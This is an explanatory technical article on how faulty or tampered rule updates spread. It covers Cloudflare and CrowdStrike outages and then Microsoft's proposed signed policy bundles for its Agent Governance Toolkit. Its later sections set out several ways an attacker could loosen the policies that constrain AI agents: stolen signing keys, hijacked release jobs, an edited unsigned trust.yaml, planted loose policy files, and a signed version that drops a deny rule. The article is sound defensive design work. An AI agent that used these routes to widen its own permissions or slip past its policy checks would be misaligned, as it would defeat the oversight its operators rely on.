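If an update to the public blocklist includes a hook that runs a program, it is safer for the loader to reject the whole update, keep the previous version and alert someone. Dropping only the hook would keep the blocklist current, but a blocklist has no reason to run programs, so the hook suggests that an attacker controls the source and may have removed some deny rules too.

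## Firewall and endpoint rule updates that failed everywhere at once

Limits on what an outside rule can do, like those Suricata introduced, don't prevent honest mistakes by a trusted supplier. Faulty updates from two large security companies spread worldwide before anyone could stop them, with no attacker involved. Cloudflare, which relays and filters traffic for many websites, had one outage from such an update in 2019 and two in 2025. In 2024, an update from CrowdStrike, whose software watches company computers for attacks, crashed millions of Windows machines.

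### How shared firewall rules work

A web application firewall (WAF) inspects requests to a website and stops those that look like attacks. Cloudflare (2025) describes a rule as a filter, which selects requests, and an action, such as "block", "log" or "skip".

The OWASP Core Rule Set is the best-known free collection of such rules. Volunteers at OWASP, a software security non-profit, maintain it, test it automatically against sample requests, and publish numbered releases. Operators who manage their own installation decide when to upgrade.

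The rules look for general signs of an attack, such as database commands typed into a search box, so they sometimes block harmless requests. To limit these false alarms, the Core Rule Set gives each match points and blocks a request when its total reaches a threshold. By default one serious match is enough, but operators can raise the threshold. They can also choose among four "paranoia levels"; the highest catches the most attacks but raises the most false alarms. If a rule misfires on one page, they can switch it off there.

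Some providers also tune their rules on live traffic. AWS, for example, first runs candidate rules in a mode that counts matches without blocking anything.

### Fixed and default versions at AWS

Customers of AWS's firewall can add "managed rule groups", which are ready-made sets of rules from AWS or other vendors. For groups with versions, they can fix one version, which AWS calls static, or follow the default version, which the provider chooses. AWS's *Best practices for handling managed rule group versions* gives different advice for each choice, because each leaves the customer with a different job:

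| | Static version | Default version |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts an upgrade | The customer | The provider |
| When a faulty new version arrives | After the customer adopts it | When the provider makes it the default |
| When an urgent new rule arrives | Usually after the customer upgrades | Automatically |
| The customer's main job | Test and adopt new versions before the old one expires | Test each announced version before the switch |

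AWS announces a new default version of its own rule groups at least a week before switching to it. Customers can test the new version during that week, or postpone the switch by pinning their current one. But AWS sends the announcement only to customers who have signed up for notifications and doesn't record the switch in its change log, so everyone else gets the new default without notice.

AWS may skip its usual stages to deal with a critical security risk. If a new default causes too many false alarms, AWS can restore the old one in all its regions, usually in less than ten minutes.

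A static version is less secure than a hash pin. One page of the AWS documentation describes static versions as unchangeable until they expire, but AWS notes in its general guide that a provider may occasionally update them, for example to respond to a new threat. The stricter promise may apply only to AWS's own rules, since the general guide also covers other vendors' rules. If a customer is still using a static version when it expires, AWS switches them to the default version. A customer who had put off upgrading for fear of a bad update would then get new rules they had not tested.

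Publishers of shared agent policies could give the same week's notice of routine changes, so that each organisation can test them on its own agents while the old version is still in force.

### Four faulty updates

| Date | Faulty change | Effect | Duration | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July 2019 | One Cloudflare firewall rule | Cloudflare lost about 80% of its traffic | 27 minutes | Engineers switched the firewall off worldwide and restored it 45 minutes later |
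| 19 July 2024 | CrowdStrike's Channel File 291, a file of detection patterns | More than 8.5 million Windows machines crashed | 78 minutes until CrowdStrike withdrew the file, ten days until about 99% of machines were back online | A corrected file, and manual repair of machines that kept crashing |
| 18 November 2025 | Cloudflare's bot-detection file | Most of Cloudflare's core traffic stopped | About three hours, with some services down for longer | Engineers restored an older file and restarted the proxy |
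| 5 December 2025 | A Cloudflare setting that turned off a test tool | Customers with 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic got error pages | 25 minutes | Engineers reversed the change |

Some of the published figures differ. Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024) gives a count of 8.5 million machines, while The Hacker News (2024) reports only "millions". Cloudflare's post-mortem dates the start of the November outage to 11:20 UTC in its text and 11:28 in its timeline. Both times are more than three hours before the main repair at 14:30, so the two hours and ten minutes given in *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's later repair plan, seems too short.

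The 2019 rule was meant to detect cross-site scripting, an attack that plants hostile code in a web page. Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, explains that its text pattern included a part equivalent to "anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything". The software tried one way after another of dividing the text between the first two parts. For a text that consists of "x=" and n more x's, Graham-Cumming gives 23 steps for one x, 33 for two, 45 for three and 555 for 20. These counts fit the formula

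```
steps = n² + 7n + 15
```

At that rate, 1,000 x's would take about a million steps. The rule used up the processors that handled web traffic across Cloudflare's whole network. Engineers had released it in a mode that blocks nothing, but the software still had to run the pattern.

CrowdStrike's program, Falcon, receives its detection patterns in "channel files". According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), patterns of one new type had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm for months because earlier patterns accepted anything in the last field. On 19 July 2024, a new pattern required particular content in that field, so the program tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist. This part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole machine.

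The November 2025 file listed the traits, or features, that a machine-learning model uses to tell bots from human visitors. A change to database permissions caused duplicate entries in the file. The file normally held about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past 200, the limit for Cloudflare's proxy, the program that relays traffic. Cloudflare (2025) says the file doubled in size, but that would give only about 120 features. The newer version of the proxy crashed. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots turned away many real people.

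In December 2025, Cloudflare was increasing how much of each request its firewall could examine, to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular web framework. An internal test tool couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers turned it off with a switch designed to disable faulty rules quickly. They had never used the switch on that type of rule, and doing so triggered a years-old bug in Cloudflare's older proxy, which then returned error pages to visitors.

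### How the faults got past the tests

Each of these updates triggered a bug in the program that read it. In 2019 Cloudflare's automated tests confirmed that the firewall blocked and allowed the right requests, but they didn't measure processing time. Weeks earlier, engineers had also accidentally removed a safeguard against excessive processing.

CrowdStrike checked Channel File 291 before release, but its validator was written as if Falcon would supply all 21 values. As a result, it approved a file that Falcon couldn't handle. A separate validator can always behave differently from the actual program, so the safest test is to load every new file into that program. CrowdStrike has since added pre-release tests for each new pattern.

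In November 2025, Cloudflare's proxy detected that the file was too large, but its code crashed instead of handling the error. A size check is useful only if the program can respond safely when the check fails, for example by keeping the file it already has.

Stronger proof of origin would not have prevented these outages. According to CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024), Falcon already accepted channel files only from servers with the expected certificate and compared each file with a SHA-256 hash. A faulty file from CrowdStrike's own servers would pass both checks. It would also pass a signature check, because CrowdStrike had released the file intentionally. Cloudflare's updates would pass these checks for the same reason. Human review didn't prevent the 2019 outage either, since Cloudflare's staff had approved the rule before its release.

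### Why rules spread faster than software

Both companies already used staged rollouts for their software, sending each update to a small share of machines first and to more only if nothing broke. In 2019 Cloudflare's new software went first to its own employees, then to some non-paying customers, then to three test sites with a mixture of customers, and finally to everyone. CrowdStrike also released Falcon in stages, and its customers could stay one or two versions behind.

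Rules and settings skipped these stages. Cloudflare sent them through a system that delivered 99% of changes to every machine within 2.3 seconds. CrowdStrike's customers could delay updates to Falcon itself, but not channel files. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) calls this content "configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver". That is technically correct, but the data determined which instructions the kernel driver carried out.

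The companies had good reason to update rules quickly, because attackers soon exploit newly published flaws. In May 2019 Cloudflare used its fast updates to block attacks on a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software, and it saw a huge spike in attempts soon after the flaw became public. Its firewall team handled 476 rule changes in 60 days, about one every three hours. Software releases took hours or days to pass through every stage, so rule releases staged the same way would often overlap unless the team combined them.

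But none of the four faulty changes was an urgent defence. The 2019 rule was a minor edit, CrowdStrike's patterns gathered information on possible new attack techniques, and the bot-detection file was one of many routine updates. The December change came during urgent work, but it only turned off a tool that nobody needed at the time. Cloudflare later concluded that near-instant deployment is "rarely necessary". Both companies could have kept a fast route for emergencies and released everything else in stages.

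### Restoring a working version

In Cloudflare's 2019 outage, the first alarm came three minutes after the release, and engineers identified the firewall as the cause 15 minutes later. They had trouble switching it off because their login system depended on the network that had failed. Restoring the old rules would have taken too long because it required two complete builds of the firewall software. Turning the firewall off brought websites back but left them all without its protection, although Cloudflare's other defences kept working.

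The cause of the November 2025 outage was harder to find. A database produced a new bot-detection file every five minutes, but at first only some of its machines produced faulty files, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack and took about two hours to begin restoring an older file.

A system that falls back on a last known good copy should save one that has run without trouble for some time, because the file received just before a crash may also be faulty. Cloudflare concluded in its repair plan that tested default settings would have kept traffic moving in November, though bot detection would have been less accurate.

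CrowdStrike withdrew its file much sooner, but many machines crashed again before they could download the replacement. Staff had to repair these by hand, and machines with encrypted disks could require a recovery key. If Falcon had kept the previous file and loaded it automatically after a crash, staff might have avoided much of this work.

### What the companies changed

CrowdStrike now releases detection patterns in stages, with a waiting period at each stage, and lets customers choose when and where to install them. It also corrected the number of values and made Falcon check that a value exists before reading it.

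After the 2019 outage, Cloudflare inspected all 3,868 of its managed firewall rules for similar patterns. It also announced staged rollouts for rules, with an exception for active attacks. Other kinds of configuration could still spread everywhere in seconds, which is how both 2025 outages happened.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes a broader repair. A new system releases configuration changes gradually, monitors for errors and automatically reverses any change that causes them. If a program can't read a new file, it uses the last known good one. If that is missing too, the response depends on the service. Bot detection, for example, lets traffic through. Cloudflare also set up backup ways for staff to log in to 18 important services, and more than 200 people practised using them.

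Staff still have to decide which changes are risky enough for extra care. The day after the December outage, Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) argued that any change can cause a failure, but nobody can treat every change the same. It also argued that people's estimates of risk will always have gaps. This is a good reason to make staged rollout the automatic default, so that dangerous changes get some protection even when staff don't recognise them.

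A gradual change can still do serious damage if nobody notices it in time. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an outage that began during the repair work. A new program was supposed to remove blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted on Cloudflare's network, but it sent its request with an empty value. The server treated this as a request for every customer-owned block, and the program started deleting them all.

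Cloudflare's change withdrew the blocks gradually, so an engineer could stop it after 50 minutes, when about 1,100 of 4,306 had been withdrawn. Full recovery took about five hours according to the timeline, but six hours and seven minutes according to the text. Cloudflare now plans to automatically stop changes that spread too fast or too widely. Policy software also needs to handle empty values carefully, such as an empty allow list in APM.

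### A faulty policy at the refund desk

Suppose the retailer runs 1,000 support agents on one shared policy. The publisher adds a pattern to catch stolen card numbers, but the pattern also matches ordinary order numbers, so any agent using the new policy refuses every refund. If the policy goes to ten agents first, the other 990 keep working. The retailer can also compare the two groups and see that only the ten are refusing refunds, which it couldn't do if all the agents changed at once.

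A crash in the software that checks the policy is more dangerous if the agent fails open, meaning it treats a missing answer as permission. Suppose the new file is too large for the checker, which crashes at every request. A $1,200 refund then goes through without a human's approval. Customers have no reason to complain, so an alarm based on complaints or refused requests won't go off. The retailer should also count completed checks, because something is wrong if its agents have paid 200 refunds in an hour and the checker has recorded no decisions.

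The checker could also keep running and return a meaningless answer, as Cloudflare's older proxy did. If a missing fraud score counts as zero and zero means "safe", every refund passes. The software should treat a missing score as an error.

The retailer's agent should load its last known good policy. If it has none, it can keep answering questions and looking up orders while sending every refund to a human. The retailer shouldn't copy Cloudflare's choice to let traffic through when no usable file remains, because some extra bots on a website are tolerable for an hour, but a refund is hard to recover.

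Staged rollout works less well against a rule that is too loose. Suppose the new policy raises the limit to $50,000, one refund request in 1,000 is for more than $500, and the ten test agents handle 200 requests an hour between them. The chance that they receive even one large request in the first hour is

```
1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%
```

After a full day it would be about 99%, but someone would still have to notice that the agent had paid without asking. A saved test request for $1,200 would reveal the error before any agent loaded the policy. A sensible release process therefore combines several checks:

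1. Load the new policy into the same version of the checker that the agents use, and reject it if the checker crashes or responds too slowly.
2. Replay saved requests, including a $200 refund that the agent should pay, a $1,200 refund that should go to a human and a customer-data export that the checker should block.
3. Send the policy to ten agents for a day and compare their refusals, payments and completed checks with those of the other agents.
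4. Widen the release in steps, and restore the old policy automatically if the figures diverge.
5. Keep a last known good copy on every machine, and load it without waiting for the network if the new policy fails.

An urgent deny rule can't wait a day, but the first two steps might take only seconds, and the ten agents could test the rule for a few minutes before the rest receive it. That test would have been long enough to expose the 2019 rule, which set off alarms within three minutes. It would also add little to the time agents spend without a new protection, which was the main drawback of a seven-day delay.

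The retailer's staff also need a way to withdraw a policy without using the agents it governs. If they normally ask an agent to edit and publish policies, a rule that blocks every tool would also stop the agent from removing that rule. Cloudflare's engineers had a similar problem when they couldn't log in through their own failed network.

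## Microsoft's proposal for signed policy bundles

APM, Claude Code and Rampart load shared rules without checking a signature from the person who approved them. Microsoft has designed a system for its Agent Governance Toolkit that would check such a signature. The design, record 0029, dates from 29 May 2026. It combines pins, a lockfile, signatures and a transparency log with limits on what each publisher's policies may contain.

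Microsoft (2026) released the toolkit in April and described it as the first to address all ten risks on OWASP's list for AI agents, which includes supply chain attacks. Eight weeks later, in record 0029, Microsoft wrote that the toolkit loaded policy files without verifying them, which it called "a trust hole". Someone who could write to the policy folder or intercept a download could silently change the rules for every agent in a deployment.

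### Still a proposal in June 2026

On 7 June 2026, Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records*, an index of the toolkit's design decisions, still listed record 0029 as "proposed", meaning under review. The system may still have been built by then, because the index also listed record 0010, on keeping keys in protected hardware, as proposed even though part of it had already shipped in version 4.0.0.

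The release notes are better evidence. In Microsoft's *Releases*, the notes for version 4.0.0 (1 June) list 0029 only under documentation, and those for version 4.1.0 (9 June) don't mention bundles, a trust file or a policy lockfile. By then the toolkit could check plugin hashes and the signatures on agent registrations, but neither check covers policies.

Record 0029 also depends on unfinished work. It describes all the records it builds on as accepted, but the index lists two of them, 0007 and 0008, as proposed. The system takes its method of finding publishers' keys from 0007 and its hashing and logging from 0008, though Microsoft's *ADR 0008* (2026) is mainly about whose policy applies when agents from two companies deal with each other.

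In June Microsoft announced that the toolkit's next version would adopt a new policy format, the Agent Control Specification, which lets teams write rules in Rego, an established policy language. According to Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, a policy can name parent files by https address. That page mentions no signature or hash check for the parents. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* explains that the toolkit finds and merges the files before the new engine receives them, so any check would have to happen at that stage.

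The new engine's Python package is separate from the signed-bundle system, though its name is similar to the commands in 0029. Microsoft's *agt-policies* describes one defence against local tampering. The package writes the merged Rego rules outside the agent's working folder, so the agent can't overwrite them before the engine reads them. To check whether its version verifies policies, a team can add a harmless comment to a policy file on a test machine and restart the agent. If the policy loads without an error or warning, that version isn't checking the file's hash.

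### One signature for the whole bundle

Suppose Policyworks, the invented publisher of the retailer's refund policy, adopts Microsoft's format. It packs the policy into one archive:

```
manifest.json           publisher, name, version, date,
                        hash of every file, required bundles
policies/refunds.yaml   the rules
attestations/           optional build records
LICENSE
```

Policyworks signs only the manifest, but the signature protects the rules too, because the manifest contains their hashes. The bundle as a whole gets a single fingerprint:

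```
content hash = SHA-256(manifest in a standard form)
```

The standard form specifies details such as spacing and the order of fields, so the same manifest always produces the same bytes. If someone raises the refund limit in refunds.yaml, the file no longer matches its hash in the manifest. If they also update the manifest to match, the signature check fails.

The manifest also lists any other bundles the policy requires, each by publisher and exact content hash. A change to the spending-cap policy therefore can't reach the retailer through the refund policy until Policyworks releases a new version. This also slows fixes. In a chain of four bundles, a fix to the lowest one has to pass through three other publishers, which takes six days if each needs two days.

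Under the proposed format, the loader must reject any file in the archive that the manifest doesn't list, but the attestations folder may hold proof that the transparency log contains the bundle. Policyworks can get that proof only after it has finished the manifest, so the manifest can't include the proof's hash. Microsoft would have to exempt the proof from the rule or keep it elsewhere, such as in the lockfile, which already has a field for it.

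### A list of trusted publishers that starts empty

Each deployment has a file called trust.yaml, which names the publishers whose bundles it accepts. The list starts empty, and Microsoft gives itself no automatic place on it. In simplified form, the retailer's entry for Policyworks might be:

```
publisher:     policyworks.example
signing key:   sha256:9f1a...
recovery key:  sha256:44c2...
min version:   1.2.0
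may contain:   deny rules, allow rules, approval rules
```

The loader fetches Policyworks' current keys from the publisher's website but accepts a signature only if the key's hash is also in the trust file. If an intruder adds a key to the website, the loader rejects signatures made with it. A bundle's identity always includes its publisher, so a stranger can't replace the refund policy by publishing another policy called support-refunds.

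The minimum version protects against rollback only if the retailer keeps raising it. By default, the loader also rejects bundles more than a year old. That limits how long an agent can run on outdated rules, but a good refund policy would also stop loading after a year unless Policyworks reissued it.

### Permissions derived from the rules

A publisher can declare in the manifest what kinds of rules a bundle contains. The declaration helps human reviewers, but the loader doesn't rely on it. It reads the rules and sorts them into six kinds: deny rules, allow rules, outgoing network access, cost limits, content filters and human approval. Then it checks that

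```
kinds found in the bundle ⊆ kinds this publisher may supply
```

A dishonest author could describe a bundle as a set of cost limits but include a rule that allows `export_customer_records`. If the trust file doesn't let that author supply allow rules, the loader finds the rule and refuses the bundle. Unless the operator has made an exception, the loader also refuses any section it doesn't recognise, because it can't determine what that section would do.

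Checking a bundle for six kinds of rules does not catch a bad value within a rule. If Policyworks raises the approval threshold from $500 to $50,000, the bundle still contains the same kinds of rules and passes.

Microsoft's sample settings also seem to restrict the wrong kind of rule. They let a community publisher supply allow rules but not deny rules. This stops a stranger from blocking tools that an agent needs, but it lets the stranger grant new permissions, which is usually more dangerous. It would also exclude every community blocklist. Most operators should instead accept only deny rules from publishers they don't know.

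Rego policies would be harder to sort. In the toolkit's YAML policies, the loader can look for entries marked "allow" or "deny", but a Rego policy computes its answer, so the loader might have to analyse the policy's code to determine what it can permit. The safe choice would be to treat Rego policies as unknown and accept them only from publishers the operator fully trusts.

### The checks in order

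Microsoft lists 17 steps for loading a bundle. Grouped together, they are:

1. Fetch the archive and note exactly what arrived, such as the git commit behind a tag.
2. Scan the archive in memory. Reject links, unlisted files, paths that lead outside the bundle, and anything over 10 MiB in total or 256 files.
3. Compute the content hash.
4. Find the publisher in the trust file, and check that the operator hasn't blocked this bundle or its signing key.
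5. Verify the signature on the manifest with one of the pinned keys.
6. Compare every file with its hash in the manifest.
7. Read the rules, work out which kinds they are, and check them against the publisher's entry. Check the bundle's version and age.
8. Find the content hash in the transparency log, check the log's own signature, and look for a revocation. If the operator requires build provenance, verify that too.
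9. Compare the content hash and the exact source with the lockfile.
10. Repeat the process for every required bundle, up to four levels deep.
11. Merge the rules, record the result in an audit log, and give the policy to the agent.

If any step fails, the bundle doesn't load. The loader never applies part of a policy or continues with a warning.

The loader interprets the files only after the signature and hashes match, which avoids the flaw in Nuclei. It also rejects YAML files that set the same value twice. Text patterns can have at most 1,024 characters and run on an engine that doesn't backtrack. Such an engine would have prevented the runaway pattern in Cloudflare's 2019 outage.

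The loader would be safer if it compared the bundle with the lockfile earlier. It has the content hash after step 3 but doesn't compare it with the lockfile until step 9, after it has parsed the rules. If the loader had a bug like Suricata's memory-corruption flaw, a bundle that would fail the comparison could exploit the bug first. If a bundle is already in the lockfile, the loader could make the comparison straight after step 3.

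The same checks can run in CI before a team deploys an agent. CI would also fail if reinstalling the policies changed the lockfile, since that would mean someone had added or altered a bundle without recording it. A scheduled job can repeat the checks in production to catch policies edited on a live machine. Using the same program everywhere avoids the kind of mismatch CrowdStrike had between its validator and its product, as long as CI and production run the same version.

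### Sigstore as evidence

A bundle loads only if its manifest is signed with a pinned, long-lived key that the publisher holds. Microsoft allows Sigstore records and SLSA attestations only as extra evidence of where a bundle came from, so a bundle with a valid Sigstore record still fails without that signature.

Microsoft wants to use a single signing method, let each deployment choose whom it trusts, and support networks with no internet connection. Sigstore's usual method fits these aims less well because it relies on outside services to confirm who is signing. It also accepts anything an approved release job signs, even if the job has been hijacked, as TanStack's was.

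The drawback is that Policyworks has to protect a private key for years, which Sigstore's short-lived keys make unnecessary. A large company with a security team can probably manage this, but a volunteer who maintains a community blocklist may keep the key on a laptop.

### Withdrawing a bad bundle

A publisher withdraws a bundle by adding a signed entry to the transparency log. The entry contains the bundle's content hash and one of four reasons: a stolen key, a compromised build, an error in the policy, or an outdated version. Operators can also block a bundle or a key in their own trust file without waiting for the publisher.

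The loader refuses a revoked bundle whatever the reason for the revocation. If Policyworks marked version 1.2.0 as outdated while tidying its catalogue, every agent that used it could have no valid policy the next time it started. Nobody can cancel a revocation, so Policyworks would have to publish a new version and every customer would have to install it. An honest publisher could stop agents at many companies at once this way. It would be safer to refuse bundles affected by a stolen key or compromised build, and only warn about outdated ones.

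Revocations can also fail to arrive. To save time and support isolated networks, the loader can use a proof, stored in the lockfile, that the log contains the bundle. This proof dates from the day of installation, so it can't show whether the publisher has revoked the bundle since. A company that relies on stored proofs needs a separate job that regularly fetches new revocations, or someone who copies them into the trust file by hand.

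### Deny rules from every bundle

An agent may load several bundles at once. The loader collects the deny rules from all of them and checks these before any allow rule:

```
deny rules in force = D1 ∪ D2 ∪ ... ∪ Dn
```

No bundle can remove, narrow or override another bundle's deny rule. Suppose the retailer also loads a reporting bundle that allows every tool whose name starts with `export_`. Policyworks' bundle denies `export_customer_records`, so the agent can export a sales chart but not the customer database.

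The drawback is that nobody downstream can make an exception to a faulty deny rule. If Policyworks accidentally blocks every refund, the retailer can't override the block with a local allow rule. It would have to restore the previous bundle in its lockfile, which works only if that version hasn't been revoked, is no more than a year old and meets the minimum version in the trust file.

### Four events

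The design's strength depends on whether a company keeps the version in its lockfile or installs a new one:

| Event | Agents that keep their locked version | A company that installs the new bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes a file under an old version number | Reject the changed file | The log check should reject it |
| A thief signs a looser version with a stolen key | Keep the old rules | Loads the looser rules, within the limits in its trust file |
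| An attacker hijacks the publisher's release system | Keep the old rules | Loads the attacker's rules if the release system can use the signing key |
| The publisher signs a version that omits one of its own deny rules | Keep the old rules | Loads the new version without the rule |

A policy file can change while keeping its old version number. If a mirror alters the policy, the signature check fails. If Policyworks itself changes the limit and signs the result as 1.2.0 again, the signature is valid but the content hash no longer matches the lockfile. A new customer has no lockfile entry yet, so it relies on the rule that the log may hold only one content hash for each publisher, name and version.

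Microsoft doesn't specify whether the log or the installer enforces that rule. Its sample settings use Sigstore's public log, which serves all kinds of software, so the installer would probably have to enforce it. A company that turns off the log requirement loses this protection. If it reinstalls the policy, the only sign of a change is a new hash next to an unchanged version number in the lockfile.

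Someone who steals Policyworks' publisher key can sign a version 1.3.0 that sets the refund limit to $50,000. The signature is valid, but the thief also has to enter the bundle in the log, where Policyworks can see it if it monitors the log. The trust file still limits which kinds of rules the bundle can contain, and other bundles' deny rules still apply.

Recovery is difficult because a publisher can revoke only a single bundle, not the signing key. Each customer can block the key, but that also blocks the good version 1.2.0, which Policyworks signed with the same key. A better first response is to block the malicious bundle by its hash, stop all updates from Policyworks and keep 1.2.0 until Policyworks signs a replacement with a new key.

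The thief could also use the key to revoke every good version. Microsoft's proposal accepts a revocation from any trusted key that nobody has blocked, and no one can undo a revocation. The attack wouldn't loosen any rules, but it could stop agents at many companies. Requiring the recovery key for revocations would prevent this, as long as Policyworks stores that key somewhere else.

If an attacker hijacks the release system, the outcome depends on where Policyworks signs its bundles. The attacker can't produce a valid bundle alone if an employee keeps the key on a separate device and compares each archive with the reviewed source before signing.

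Microsoft plans a ready-made GitHub job that builds, signs and publishes a bundle in a single run. The signing key would stay in protected hardware or a key-management service, so an attacker who hijacked the job couldn't copy the key but could still use it to sign a malicious bundle. The optional SLSA attestation for that bundle would also be genuine. Publishers with many users should therefore keep signing separate from building, even though this slows each release.

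**A signed version that omits a deny rule.** Suppose Policyworks removes the rule against exporting customer records by mistake and signs the result as version 1.3.0. The retailer installs it alongside the unchanged reporting bundle:

| | With version 1.2.0 | With version 1.3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Policyworks' deny rules | `export_customer_records`, `delete_account` | `delete_account` |
| Reporting bundle's allow rule | `export_*` | `export_*` |
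| Can the agent export customer records? | No | Yes |

Deny-union doesn't restore the missing rule, because the loader combines the deny rules from the bundles it is loading now, and version 1.2.0 is no longer among them. The rule would survive only if another loaded bundle contained it or still required the old version. Combining each new version's deny rules with those of all earlier versions would keep the rule, but then no publisher could withdraw a mistaken deny rule.

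The check on kinds of rules doesn't help either, because version 1.3.0 still contains a deny rule and so has the same kinds of rules as before. The bundle would pass even if Policyworks had deleted both deny rules, because the loader only checks whether a bundle contains too much, not whether anything is missing.

A person who compared the two policies would notice the deletion, but a reviewer looking at the lockfile would see only a new version number and a new hash. Microsoft plans a visual tool called AGT Studio that can compare two versions of a bundle, though in June 2026 the Microsoft index listed that as a proposal too.

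Software could do most of this work. Before accepting an update, the installer could compute

```
removed rules = deny rules in 1.2.0 − deny rules in 1.3.0
```

and ask for approval if the result isn't empty. It could do the same for new allow rules and higher limits. Docker uses a simpler version of this idea. Agentic AI Foundation's *Docker Sandbox Kit Spec*, from September 2026, describes a format that stores an agent's permissions inside its container image. Docker's scheme looks for changes in access when a team updates the image and automatically approves updates that don't widen it. For policy bundles, removing a deny rule would have to count as widening access.

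A list of removed rules might not show a change in how several rules interact. Saved test requests can catch such changes, and Microsoft says version 4.0.0 of the toolkit already includes a tool for replaying tests against a policy. A test that tries to export customer records would fail as soon as the retailer combined version 1.3.0 with the reporting bundle.

### The costs Microsoft concedes

Someone has to maintain the trust file and the lockfile. Microsoft considers this extra work justified because the existing loader has no defence against a planted policy file. That argument is convincing for a company with hundreds of agents. A developer with one agent and an in-house policy gains much less, since the policy can sit in the same repository as the agent's code and go through the same review.

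The first installation will fail for every new user because the trust list is empty. Microsoft plans a clear error message and a one-line command that adds a publisher and its key. The command solves this problem, but many people will copy it from the page where they found the policy. An intruder who controls that page can replace both the bundle and the key's hash, so companies should get the hash from another source, such as a contract or a known contact at the publisher.

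Refusing unknown sections also creates work for the toolkit's developers, who have to update the loader to classify each new type of rule before bundles that use it will load. Operators can exempt a publisher from this check, and some probably will after the first failed update, as pnpm's users did. The exemption would then cover everything that publisher releases later.

### The unsigned trust file

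All these checks depend on trust.yaml, which the proposed design leaves unsigned. An attacker who can edit the file can add a key, let a publisher supply more kinds of rules, or turn off the log requirement. The attacker's bundle would then pass every check.

Microsoft relies on the surrounding system to protect the trust file, for example through file permissions or a machine image that nobody can alter after deployment. The loader also records the file's hash at every start, so a monitoring system could raise an alarm when the hash changes. Microsoft lists a signed trust file as follow-up work. The loader would verify it with a key that the deploying company installs during setup. Until then, a minimum precaution is to deny the agent's own user account write access to the file.

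Someone who can edit only the lockfile can choose among bundles that trusted publishers have signed, but can't introduce their own. They could still switch an agent back to an older version of a bundle that has looser rules, so the retailer should raise the minimum version whenever an update fixes a dangerous mistake.

Microsoft wants the existing command for loading the toolkit's built-in templates to keep working, and it leaves the migration of loose YAML policy files to a later guide. It doesn't specify whether the finished toolkit will still load those files without a signature. If it does, an attacker with access to the policy folder could bypass the bundle system by planting a loose file, as before. Operators would need a setting that makes the toolkit load only verified bundles.
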